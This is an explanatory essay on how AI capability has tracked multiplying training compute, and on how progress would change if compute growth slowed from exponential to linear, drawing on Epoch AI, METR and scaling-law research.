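# How AI progress changes when growth in computing power slows from exponential to linear

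## Why multiplying computing power has brought steady progress

AI models learn from data through arithmetic, which specialized chips perform in large data centers. Developers have found that a model generally gets better when they train it with more computing power and more data, so they have kept increasing both. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models (systems that read and write text) has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The models' test results improved at a much more even pace over the same years.

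AI progress so far seems to have depended on multiplying computing power every year, but the money, electricity and chip factories this requires cannot keep multiplying at that rate indefinitely. If computing power comes to grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed factor, the same methods will yield smaller annual gains. Forecasters disagree about when that will happen, how much it will matter and whether something else will make up for the smaller gains.

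### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train one model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the numbers needed to estimate how much computation went into training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it released in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, but it uses only 49 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb that the number of operations in training is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.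 Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

The main stage of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly ten trillion trillion operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP). This excludes the later stages that teach the model to reason and follow instructions. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of that peak. At 40%, a single H100 would need about 390 years for the main stage, and ten thousand would need two weeks.

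An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the exponent in a figure like 10²⁴ counts orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knew of at the time. That is about fifty times the DeepSeek figure, or 1.7 orders of magnitude more.

### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor each year, and linearly when it increases by the same amount. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and reach 10 after a year. The exponential one multiplies by 10 every year, giving 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. The linear one adds 9 every year, giving 1, 10, 19, 28, 37. After four years, the exponential quantity is about 270 times larger. The linear quantity keeps growing, but the factor it grows by falls from 10 in the first year to about 1.3 in the fourth.

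The distinction matters because capability seems to respond to the factor by which compute grows, and hardly at all to the raw amount added. The usual name for this pattern is log-linear returns: every tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount of capability. As a formula,

capability = a + b × log10(compute)

Here log10 counts orders of magnitude, so log10 of 10²⁴ is 24. The number b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and a only sets where the scale starts. If b were 10 points on some test, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would add 10 points. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would add another 10, but would take ten times as much additional compute.

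Those are steeply diminishing returns. Developers got steady progress out of them anyway, by multiplying compute every year. If C is the compute at the start and g is the factor by which it grows each year, then after t years:

1. compute = C × gᵗ
2. log10(compute) = log10(C) + t × log10(g)
3. capability = a + b × log10(C) + t × b × log10(g)

Only t varies in the third line, so capability rises linearly, by b × log10(g) a year. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, which makes log10(g) about 0.7, so each year brings seven tenths of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. In the linear series, g falls towards 1 and the annual gain shrinks.

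### Two ways of measuring capability

The formula needs a scale for capability, and there is no natural one. Forecasters mostly use two substitutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from how different AI models perform on it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) at 150. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it.

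A model's time horizon measures its capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These times reflect how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

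The ECI and the time horizon can describe the same progress, even though one has grown linearly and the other exponentially. The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same pace for METR's chart.

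So the time horizon behaves like a power law in compute, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The log-linear formula therefore still holds if "capability" is defined as the logarithm of the horizon. Many arguments over whether AI progress is "exponential" or "linear" are about whether to measure it by the horizon or by the horizon's logarithm. On either scale, the pace of progress depends on compute continuing to multiply.

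### What else moves the line

Compute grows partly because developers spend more and partly because each dollar buys more. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, on Epoch AI's figures, while the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed growth in training compute. The periods do not match exactly, but bigger budgets account for roughly three quarters of the growth, counted in orders of magnitude. If budgets stopped growing, better chips would still multiply compute every year, but far more slowly.

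Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Developers' reports suggest gains of a similar size. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, says its K3 model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, released a year earlier. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that, before the later stages of training, a model using at most 16 billion parameters per token performs as well as V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. It attributes this partly to better selection of training data, which is also algorithmic progress.

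Falling prices and differences between developers are easy to mistake for algorithmic progress. The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this fall also reflects better hardware, pricing decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. As an example of differences between developers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly higher on the ECI than Grok 4 did nine months earlier, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. At the rate Whitfill and his co-authors estimate, nine months of better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of two to three. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the companies, from training stages that the DeepSeek count leaves out, or from the scores themselves, since Epoch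 AI sees some evidence that developers of openly released models tune them harder for benchmarks.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Forecasters usually put effective compute into the log-linear formula, because using physical compute alone would attribute the gains from better algorithms to physical compute.

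### The forecast as a chain of questions

To predict the effects of the slowdown, a forecaster first estimates how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds, which is the b in the formula. The next step is to estimate how long compute can keep multiplying. That depends on economic ceilings, the points at which money, electricity or factory output stop compute from growing at its former rate, and on physical limits, which the laws of nature set no matter how much anyone spends and which may be much further off. The forecaster then has to ask what else drives progress, above all algorithms, and whether that progress would continue at the same pace with less new hardware. Only then can the forecaster work out the effect on capability, in ECI points or hours of time horizon.

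The second and third questions are hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms by running trials, which use experiment compute, the share that a developer keeps for research instead of final training runs or customers. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a slowdown in compute therefore limits capability in two ways, through smaller training runs and through slower discovery of better methods. A forecaster who slows hardware growth but leaves algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year is assuming that having less compute for trials would hardly slow that progress.

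### Where forecasters disagree

Some expect spending limits to slow AI progress from around 2030. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* contends that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050. Construction time could also slow growth. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a computing cluster and using it, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Both forecasts concern a future slowdown, and Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects exponential growth to continue until the end of the decade. A later slowdown could still delay progress by several years. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and his co-authors find that AI reaches a 50% time horizon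 of one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

Others expect AI systems to do so much of the research that progress is faster than hardware limits would otherwise allow. In the extreme version, a "software-only singularity", AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster with no additional chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how far this has gone. Newsroom America summarizes it as finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. This is weak support for a precise number, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret it.

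Even so, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would matter. At the rates given above, it would add about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, roughly as much as would be lost if budgets stopped growing and only chip improvements remained. Whether the pace could stay doubled under those conditions depends on what limits research. AI can relieve a shortage of skilled labor, but if experiment compute is scarce, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that experiment compute is the limit, and acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity by construction. The outcome also depends on what kind of labor AI can supply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America,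 one of those tests asked models to design new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the results useful.

Another reason for doubt is that the log-linear formula summarizes past data, and its slope has already changed once. Epoch AI's figure of 14 ECI points a year is for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Training compute grew at roughly the same rate throughout, so either each tenfold increase began to produce more progress or something other than training compute began to account for some of it. Extending a line fitted to the models of mid-2024 would have predicted less than half the progress that followed.

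The scales may also be less even than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours, the range a forecast most needs, were unreliable on the tasks it then had, and its November update had to add much longer ones.

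## Measuring what a tenfold increase in compute buys

To use the log-linear formula, a forecaster needs a value for b, the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The forecaster first has to choose a scale for measuring capability, because the same improvements can look like diminishing returns on one scale, steady progress on another and exponential growth on a third.

### The same improvements on three scales

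Developers have long tracked a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a developer multiplies training compute by ten, three times over, without changing its methods. The best-known law for loss, from 2020, implies that each tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. For the ECI and for task length, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply the figures. Their paper sets out the method behind the index, using units that Epoch AI rescaled for publication. The conversion takes three steps:

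1. From Llama models of different sizes, they estimate that capability rises by 0.168 units whenever the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. A tenfold increase therefore adds 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points.
3. They fit task length in minutes as exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), so 0.39 more units multiply it by exp(3.69 × 0.39) ≈ 4.2.

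Starting from a model at 130 on the ECI, the three increases look like this:

| Training compute | Loss (start = 100) | ECI | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 130 | 8 minutes |
| 10× | 89 | 139 | 34 minutes |
| 100× | 79 | 148 | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000× | 71 | 158 | 10 hours |

The columns measure the same imaginary models in different ways. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a little less than the one before and adds 9 points to the ECI. Task length grows by 26 minutes, then by nearly two hours, then by more than seven hours.

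These numbers are rough because they come from separate studies of different models. The ECI gain from a tenfold increase in compute also varied between Llama generations, from about 7 to 11 points, which corresponds to multiplying task length by 2.8 to 5.5. The pattern in each of the three columns is more reliable than the individual entries.

### The scaling law for loss

The 2020 law comes from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power law in compute:

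loss = (C₀ / compute)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the contributions of model size and data:

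loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Since compute is proportional to N times D, a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both by about 3.2, if enough text exists. The loss then falls to 1.86.

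That is a drop of only 4%, much less than the 11% in the earlier law. But after subtracting the floor, the remaining loss falls by 29%. Ord notes that the DeepMind results bend away from a power law and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. The floor suggests a less pessimistic explanation for at least part of the bend, which is that total loss flattens because most of what remains cannot be removed.

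The DeepMind paper also changed how developers allocated their compute. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

A bigger change came with reasoning models. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models also use extra compute at run time. Loss on ordinary text doesn't measure the effect of either change, but the log-linear pattern has reappeared on other measures. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of both training compute and run-time compute.

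### Chess, weather and oil wells

Some technologies before language models also needed multiplying inputs to improve. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. Their chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship. For weather, they used the US government forecasters' supercomputers and forecast errors, and for oil, they used BP's exploratory offshore wells. In each field, they fitted performance against the logarithm of computing power.

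| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Elasticity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 0.05 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 0.05 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error about ⅓ °F smaller | 0.02–0.04 | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 0.11 | 85% |

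In chess, 242 points is about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. The elasticity is the exponent in a power law, or roughly the percentage gain in performance from 1% more computing power. With an elasticity of 0.05, ten times the computing power raises the performance measure by 12%. Economists estimate that the elasticity of national output with respect to ordinary physical capital is between 0.25 and 0.4. Computing power mattered so much in these fields because it grew so fast, by 38% to 145% a year.

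The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that a fitted line on computing power accounts for. Algorithms were improving over the same decades, and Thompson and colleagues accept that their shares include the changes in algorithms that developers needed to make use of more computing power. For chess, they cite a study which found that a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat in the 1990s. The remaining 12% for chess therefore probably understates what everything except computing power contributed.

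The researchers rely on engineers' own experiments to establish cause and effect. Weather forecasters, for example, can test whether a faster computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power improves results, but they don't show how much of the historical gain came from it. Data are also sparse in two of the fields. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded five usable observations. The oil result covers only one of four intended companies, and the researchers first removed a trend for wells getting harder to find.

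The data also do not establish whether returns to compute are log-linear or follow a power law. Thompson's team argue for log-linear returns over the power law that economists usually assume, but their power-law fits explain about as much of the variation in most fields, and more in Go. With exponents this small, the two curves nearly coincide over the observed range. They would eventually diverge, so a forecast that reaches many orders of magnitude ahead depends on which curve the forecaster assumes.

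In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimate a higher elasticity, about 0.20, for AI research as a whole. At that value, ten times the computing capital would raise research output, measured in papers, patents and benchmark records, by 58%. They inferred this elasticity from the share of research organizations' output that does not go to payroll, then checked it against the historical series. The estimate covers a whole field, including its researchers, so it does not apply to formulas for a single model.

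### What the ECI trend leaves open

The ECI is the longest consistent record for current models. Epoch AI fits its trend of 14 points a year to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. These range from o1-mini, which scored 137 in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June 2026. The slower trend of 6 points a year covers ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, to GPT-4.5, which scored 138 in February 2025.

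Frontier scores have since matched or exceeded the faster line. Extended to early November 2026, the line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, raise the possibility that AI's own contributions to research are speeding up progress, but caution that this is one data point.

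The size of the speed-up depends on when the earlier period starts. In a previous analysis with data back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. The speed-up also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found that three had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. Still, computers can check answers automatically in mathematics and programming, which makes these the easiest subjects for reinforcement learning.

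Training compute did not speed up along with the scores, so the trend alone cannot give b. With compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, write the annual gain as

annual gain = 0.7 × b + s

where s stands for everything else that improves models, such as better algorithms, better data and more run-time compute. A forecaster who sets s to zero gets a b of about 9 points from the older trend and 20 from the newer one. Taking b as 9 instead, from the comparison of Llama models, leaves an s of nearly 8 points a year in the reasoning era. Both versions fit the past equally well. If growth in compute then halved, to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, and s stayed the same, the first forecaster would expect to lose 7 points a year and the second about 3.

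More years of data would not help much in separating the effect of compute from that of methods, because both have improved in nearly every year. A forecaster needs models that differ in compute but share the same methods, so Ho and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within a family. By their estimate of 9 points for a tenfold increase, growth in training compute alone would account for slightly more than the whole 6 points a year gained before reasoning models. But algorithms also improved in those years, so 9 is probably too high for the largest models of that period.

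### Whether this is brute force

In his Forethought essay, Ord treats log-linear returns as a bad sign in themselves. Computer scientists usually consider a method a failure if the resources it needs multiply with every step of progress, because the crudest methods, which try every possible answer, behave that way. GPT-3 needed about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord observes that in most areas of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

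Ord thinks better algorithms do not answer the objection. He uses an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Every level of quality then takes less compute, but the next level still takes the same multiple of the last. If quality is measured as accuracy, meaning the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in methods they consider practical.

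His complaint is that scaling is inefficient, not that developers were foolish to do it. They had room to increase spending by a factor of thousands, and the prize might be a large share of all human labor. Financial returns could also rise much faster than technical measures of quality. But he thinks the inefficiency leaves an opening for another approach that learns with far less, as people do.

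The 20th power, however, applies to progress measured by loss. On the figures from Ho and colleagues, task length grows as compute to the power 0.62, so the compute required grows as task length to the power 1.6. Doubling the length of task a model can finish takes about three times the compute. Returns still diminish, since ten times the compute gives only four times the length, but by Ord's own standard this is ordinary and manageable. Whether progress counts as brute force therefore depends on which scale is closer to what people want from AI, and for most paid work task length seems the better candidate.

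### Longer tasks from fewer mistakes

A more direct reply explains how small technical gains could produce large practical ones. An online post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, argues that most evidence for log-linear returns comes from questions with a single step, whereas valuable work has many. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the argument and test it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes k steps with probability p^k. The length at which its chance of success has fallen to s is

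k = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s for the whole task is 50%, a model that is 90% reliable on each step can handle tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability it can handle tasks of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the feasible task length by ten.

The formula shows less than its supporters sometimes suggest. When p is close to 1, the feasible task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If a tenfold increase in compute cut that error rate by 11%, as it does loss in Kaplan's law, the feasible length would rise by only 12%. The fourfold rise in the worked example requires the error rate to fall by three quarters. The reply therefore depends on the empirical claim that reliability on each step improves much faster than loss does.

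Sinha's team tested this on a simple task that isolates reliability because it needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They ran the task on seven openly available models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

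All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models still kept going for clearly more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because most of these models would have scored about the same on a short test. But no family had more than four sizes, which the researchers considered too few to fit a scaling law.

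They also found that the formula's main assumption, a constant error rate per step, fails. Even the best of the seven models dropped below 50% within 15 turns, which would imply about 95% reliability per step if the assumption held. Its accuracy on the first step was much higher than that, so it got worse as it went. Its own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

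Finally, they measured how many steps leading models of 2025 could carry out in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, the first two differ by only about 0.04 percentage points of reliability per step, 99.99% against 99.95%. These results are weak evidence about training compute, since the models come from different companies and all of them reason before answering. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100. Adding up numbers is also an artificial test, and in real work a model can often notice a mistake and fix it. The experiments make it credible that more compute lets models complete longer tasks even when scores on short tests barely improve, but they do not show how much longer the tasks become for a given increase in compute.

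### How the measurement goes wrong

Saturated benchmarks are the most familiar problem. The statistical model behind the ECI assumes that scores on any one test follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, most steeply in the middle, and α sets the steepness. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11%, Mistral 7B 54% and the first GPT-4 92%, according to Epoch AI's data. On a harder set modeled on a high-school contest, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 later reached 91%. Returns to compute can therefore seem to end or begin with GPT-4, depending on which test is used.

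The ECI avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty. It is weakest at the top of the scale, where few models have done well on the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are.

Run-time compute causes a subtler error, because plotting scores against training compute makes gains from run-time compute look like gains from training. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138 on the ECI when it answered directly and 142.5 with the same training but a large allowance for reasoning. On the figures above, that 4.5-point gain is about half of what a tenfold increase in training compute produces. Its score on the contest problems rose from 36% to 78%. Since reasoning models arrived, developers have increased run-time compute and reinforcement learning together, so their effects are hard to separate afterwards.

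Forecasts based only on training budgets can quickly become outdated for the same reason. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported in an undated summary that increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had raised the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. It projected 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. Record pass rates were already higher when the summary appeared, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

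Comparing models built with different algorithms distorts the estimate most. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning version, scored 140 less than a month later. Fitting one line to older and newer models attributes such gains to compute. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, distorts the estimate in the opposite direction, because the small model's training compute excludes the compute used to train the larger one. Ho's team therefore excluded distilled models and compared only models that shared a training recipe. They found enough data for three families, the newest from July 2024, before the first reasoning model. Nobody has published an equally clean estimate for today's leading models.

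## Working out what slower compute growth does to the pace of progress

A forecaster can work out much of a slowdown's effect without knowing b precisely. In the log-linear formula, b multiplies the logarithm of compute, so it cancels out of the ratio between one year's gain and another's. If compute grew fivefold last year and grows 1.4-fold this year, the gain from compute falls by about four fifths, whether a tenfold increase adds 9 ECI points or 20. Better algorithms add further gains.

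### Compute that still multiplies

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, capability rises by b × log10(g) a year, and compute takes 1 / log10(g) years to grow tenfold. The table applies these formulas to growth rates that Epoch AI has estimated.

| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 1.4 |
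| 3.3× | total capacity of AI chips, 2022 to 2025 | 1.9 |
| 2.5× | computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |
| 1.49× | computation per dollar, since 2023 | 5.8 |
| 1.4× | computation per dollar, older estimate | 6.8 |

The last two rows apply if spending levels off but price-performance keeps improving. The yearly gain then drops and stays constant at the lower level. If compute grows 1.49× a year, the yearly gain is a quarter of what it is at 5× a year.

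### Compute that only adds up

Suppose instead that the world starts with computing capacity K and adds the same amount A every year. After t years it has K + A × t, and the gain over the following year is

gain = b × log10(1 + A / (K + A × t))

For small x, log10(1 + x) is about 0.43x. Once the additions have far outgrown the original K, this simplifies to

gain ≈ 0.43 × b / t

The yearly gain therefore falls roughly as 1/t, so the gain in year 20 is about half the gain in year 10. Going from K to 10K takes 9K/A years, and going from 10K to 100K takes 90K/A years. Each further tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the one before.

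Even this assumes that chips last forever. If each chip works for L years, capacity stops growing once it equals L years' worth of additions. From then on, new chips only replace worn-out ones, and compute contributes nothing further to progress.

### What happens when purchases freeze

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. It fitted that rate to quarterly chip sales, but when sales grow steadily the total grows at the same rate. Call last year's capacity 1 and this year's 3.3, so that this year's additions were 2.3. Now freeze the additions at 2.3 a year:

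1. Next year's capacity is 5.6, which is 1.7 times this year's.
2. The gain is b × log10(1.7), or 0.23b. Before the freeze it was b × log10(3.3), or 0.52b. Progress from compute has dropped at once to 44% of its old pace.
3. In the tenth year capacity goes from 24.0 to 26.3, and the gain is 8% of the old pace.

Buyers in this example don't cut their purchases, but they add only 2.3 units of new capacity in the first year, whereas keeping the old pace would take 7.6. The next tenfold increase in total capacity takes 13 years, compared with 1.9 before the freeze, and the one after that takes about 130.

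The result does not depend much on the starting rate. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth would slow to 51% of its old pace in the first year of a freeze and to 10% by the tenth.

The next table compares this freeze with two variants. In one, chips last exactly six years. In the other, buyers hold their spending constant, and each dollar buys 49% more computation every year.

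| Year after the freeze | Same capacity added, chips never wear out | Same capacity added, chips last six years | Same money spent, chips never wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 60% |
| 2 | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 14% | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 34% |

*(Yearly gain from compute, as a share of the gain before the freeze)*

When spending stays level, compute still grows faster than linearly, although level spending is often taken to mean linear growth. As the last column shows, the fixed budget buys more computation each year, so capacity eventually grows by 49% a year, and progress from compute settles at about a third of its old pace. Over ten years capacity grows about 113-fold, compared with 8-fold when the amount of compute added each year stays fixed. For growth to be linear, both spending and price-performance must stop rising. Whether price-performance will stop rising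 depends partly on physical limits to chip efficiency.

Chip wear has little effect while computing capacity is growing fast, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than six years old make up less than a thousandth of the stock. Once annual chip production stops growing, the lifespan of chips limits total capacity. If chips last six years, capacity levels off five years after production freezes, at 4.2 times its size at the freeze. If they last three years, it levels off after two years, at 2.1 times.

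Estimates of that lifespan vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing capacity wears out each year, which would cap the stock at about 3.3 years' worth of additions. The figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. This estimate looks pessimistic for current hardware. *Measured from the feed* (2026) allows for 3 to 7 years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that chips at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, do 5 to 6 years of intensive work and then several more of lighter work. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

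If price-performance keeps improving, computing power still grows as companies replace old chips, because each replacement does more work for the same money. Replacement leaves total computing power unchanged only when new chips are no better than old ones.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The world's total capacity is only part of what determines the size of a training run. For a single developer,

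training compute = spending on chips × speed per dollar × share of chips given to the run × length of the run

The growth rates of the four factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each factor's share of the total growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by that sum.

Epoch AI has measured this split in physical terms for leading models from 2018 onward. Performance per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. In orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have used their chips a little more efficiently each year, but the data needed to check this exist for only 22 models.

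Counting chips understates the role of money, because newer chips cost more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6-fold, while the systems' cost grew 1.9-fold. The cost of recent training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. This splits roughly into a factor of 1.4 from longer runs and a factor of 2.5 from growth in the value of the chips in use at once. The rest of the growth in training compute comes from better price-performance.

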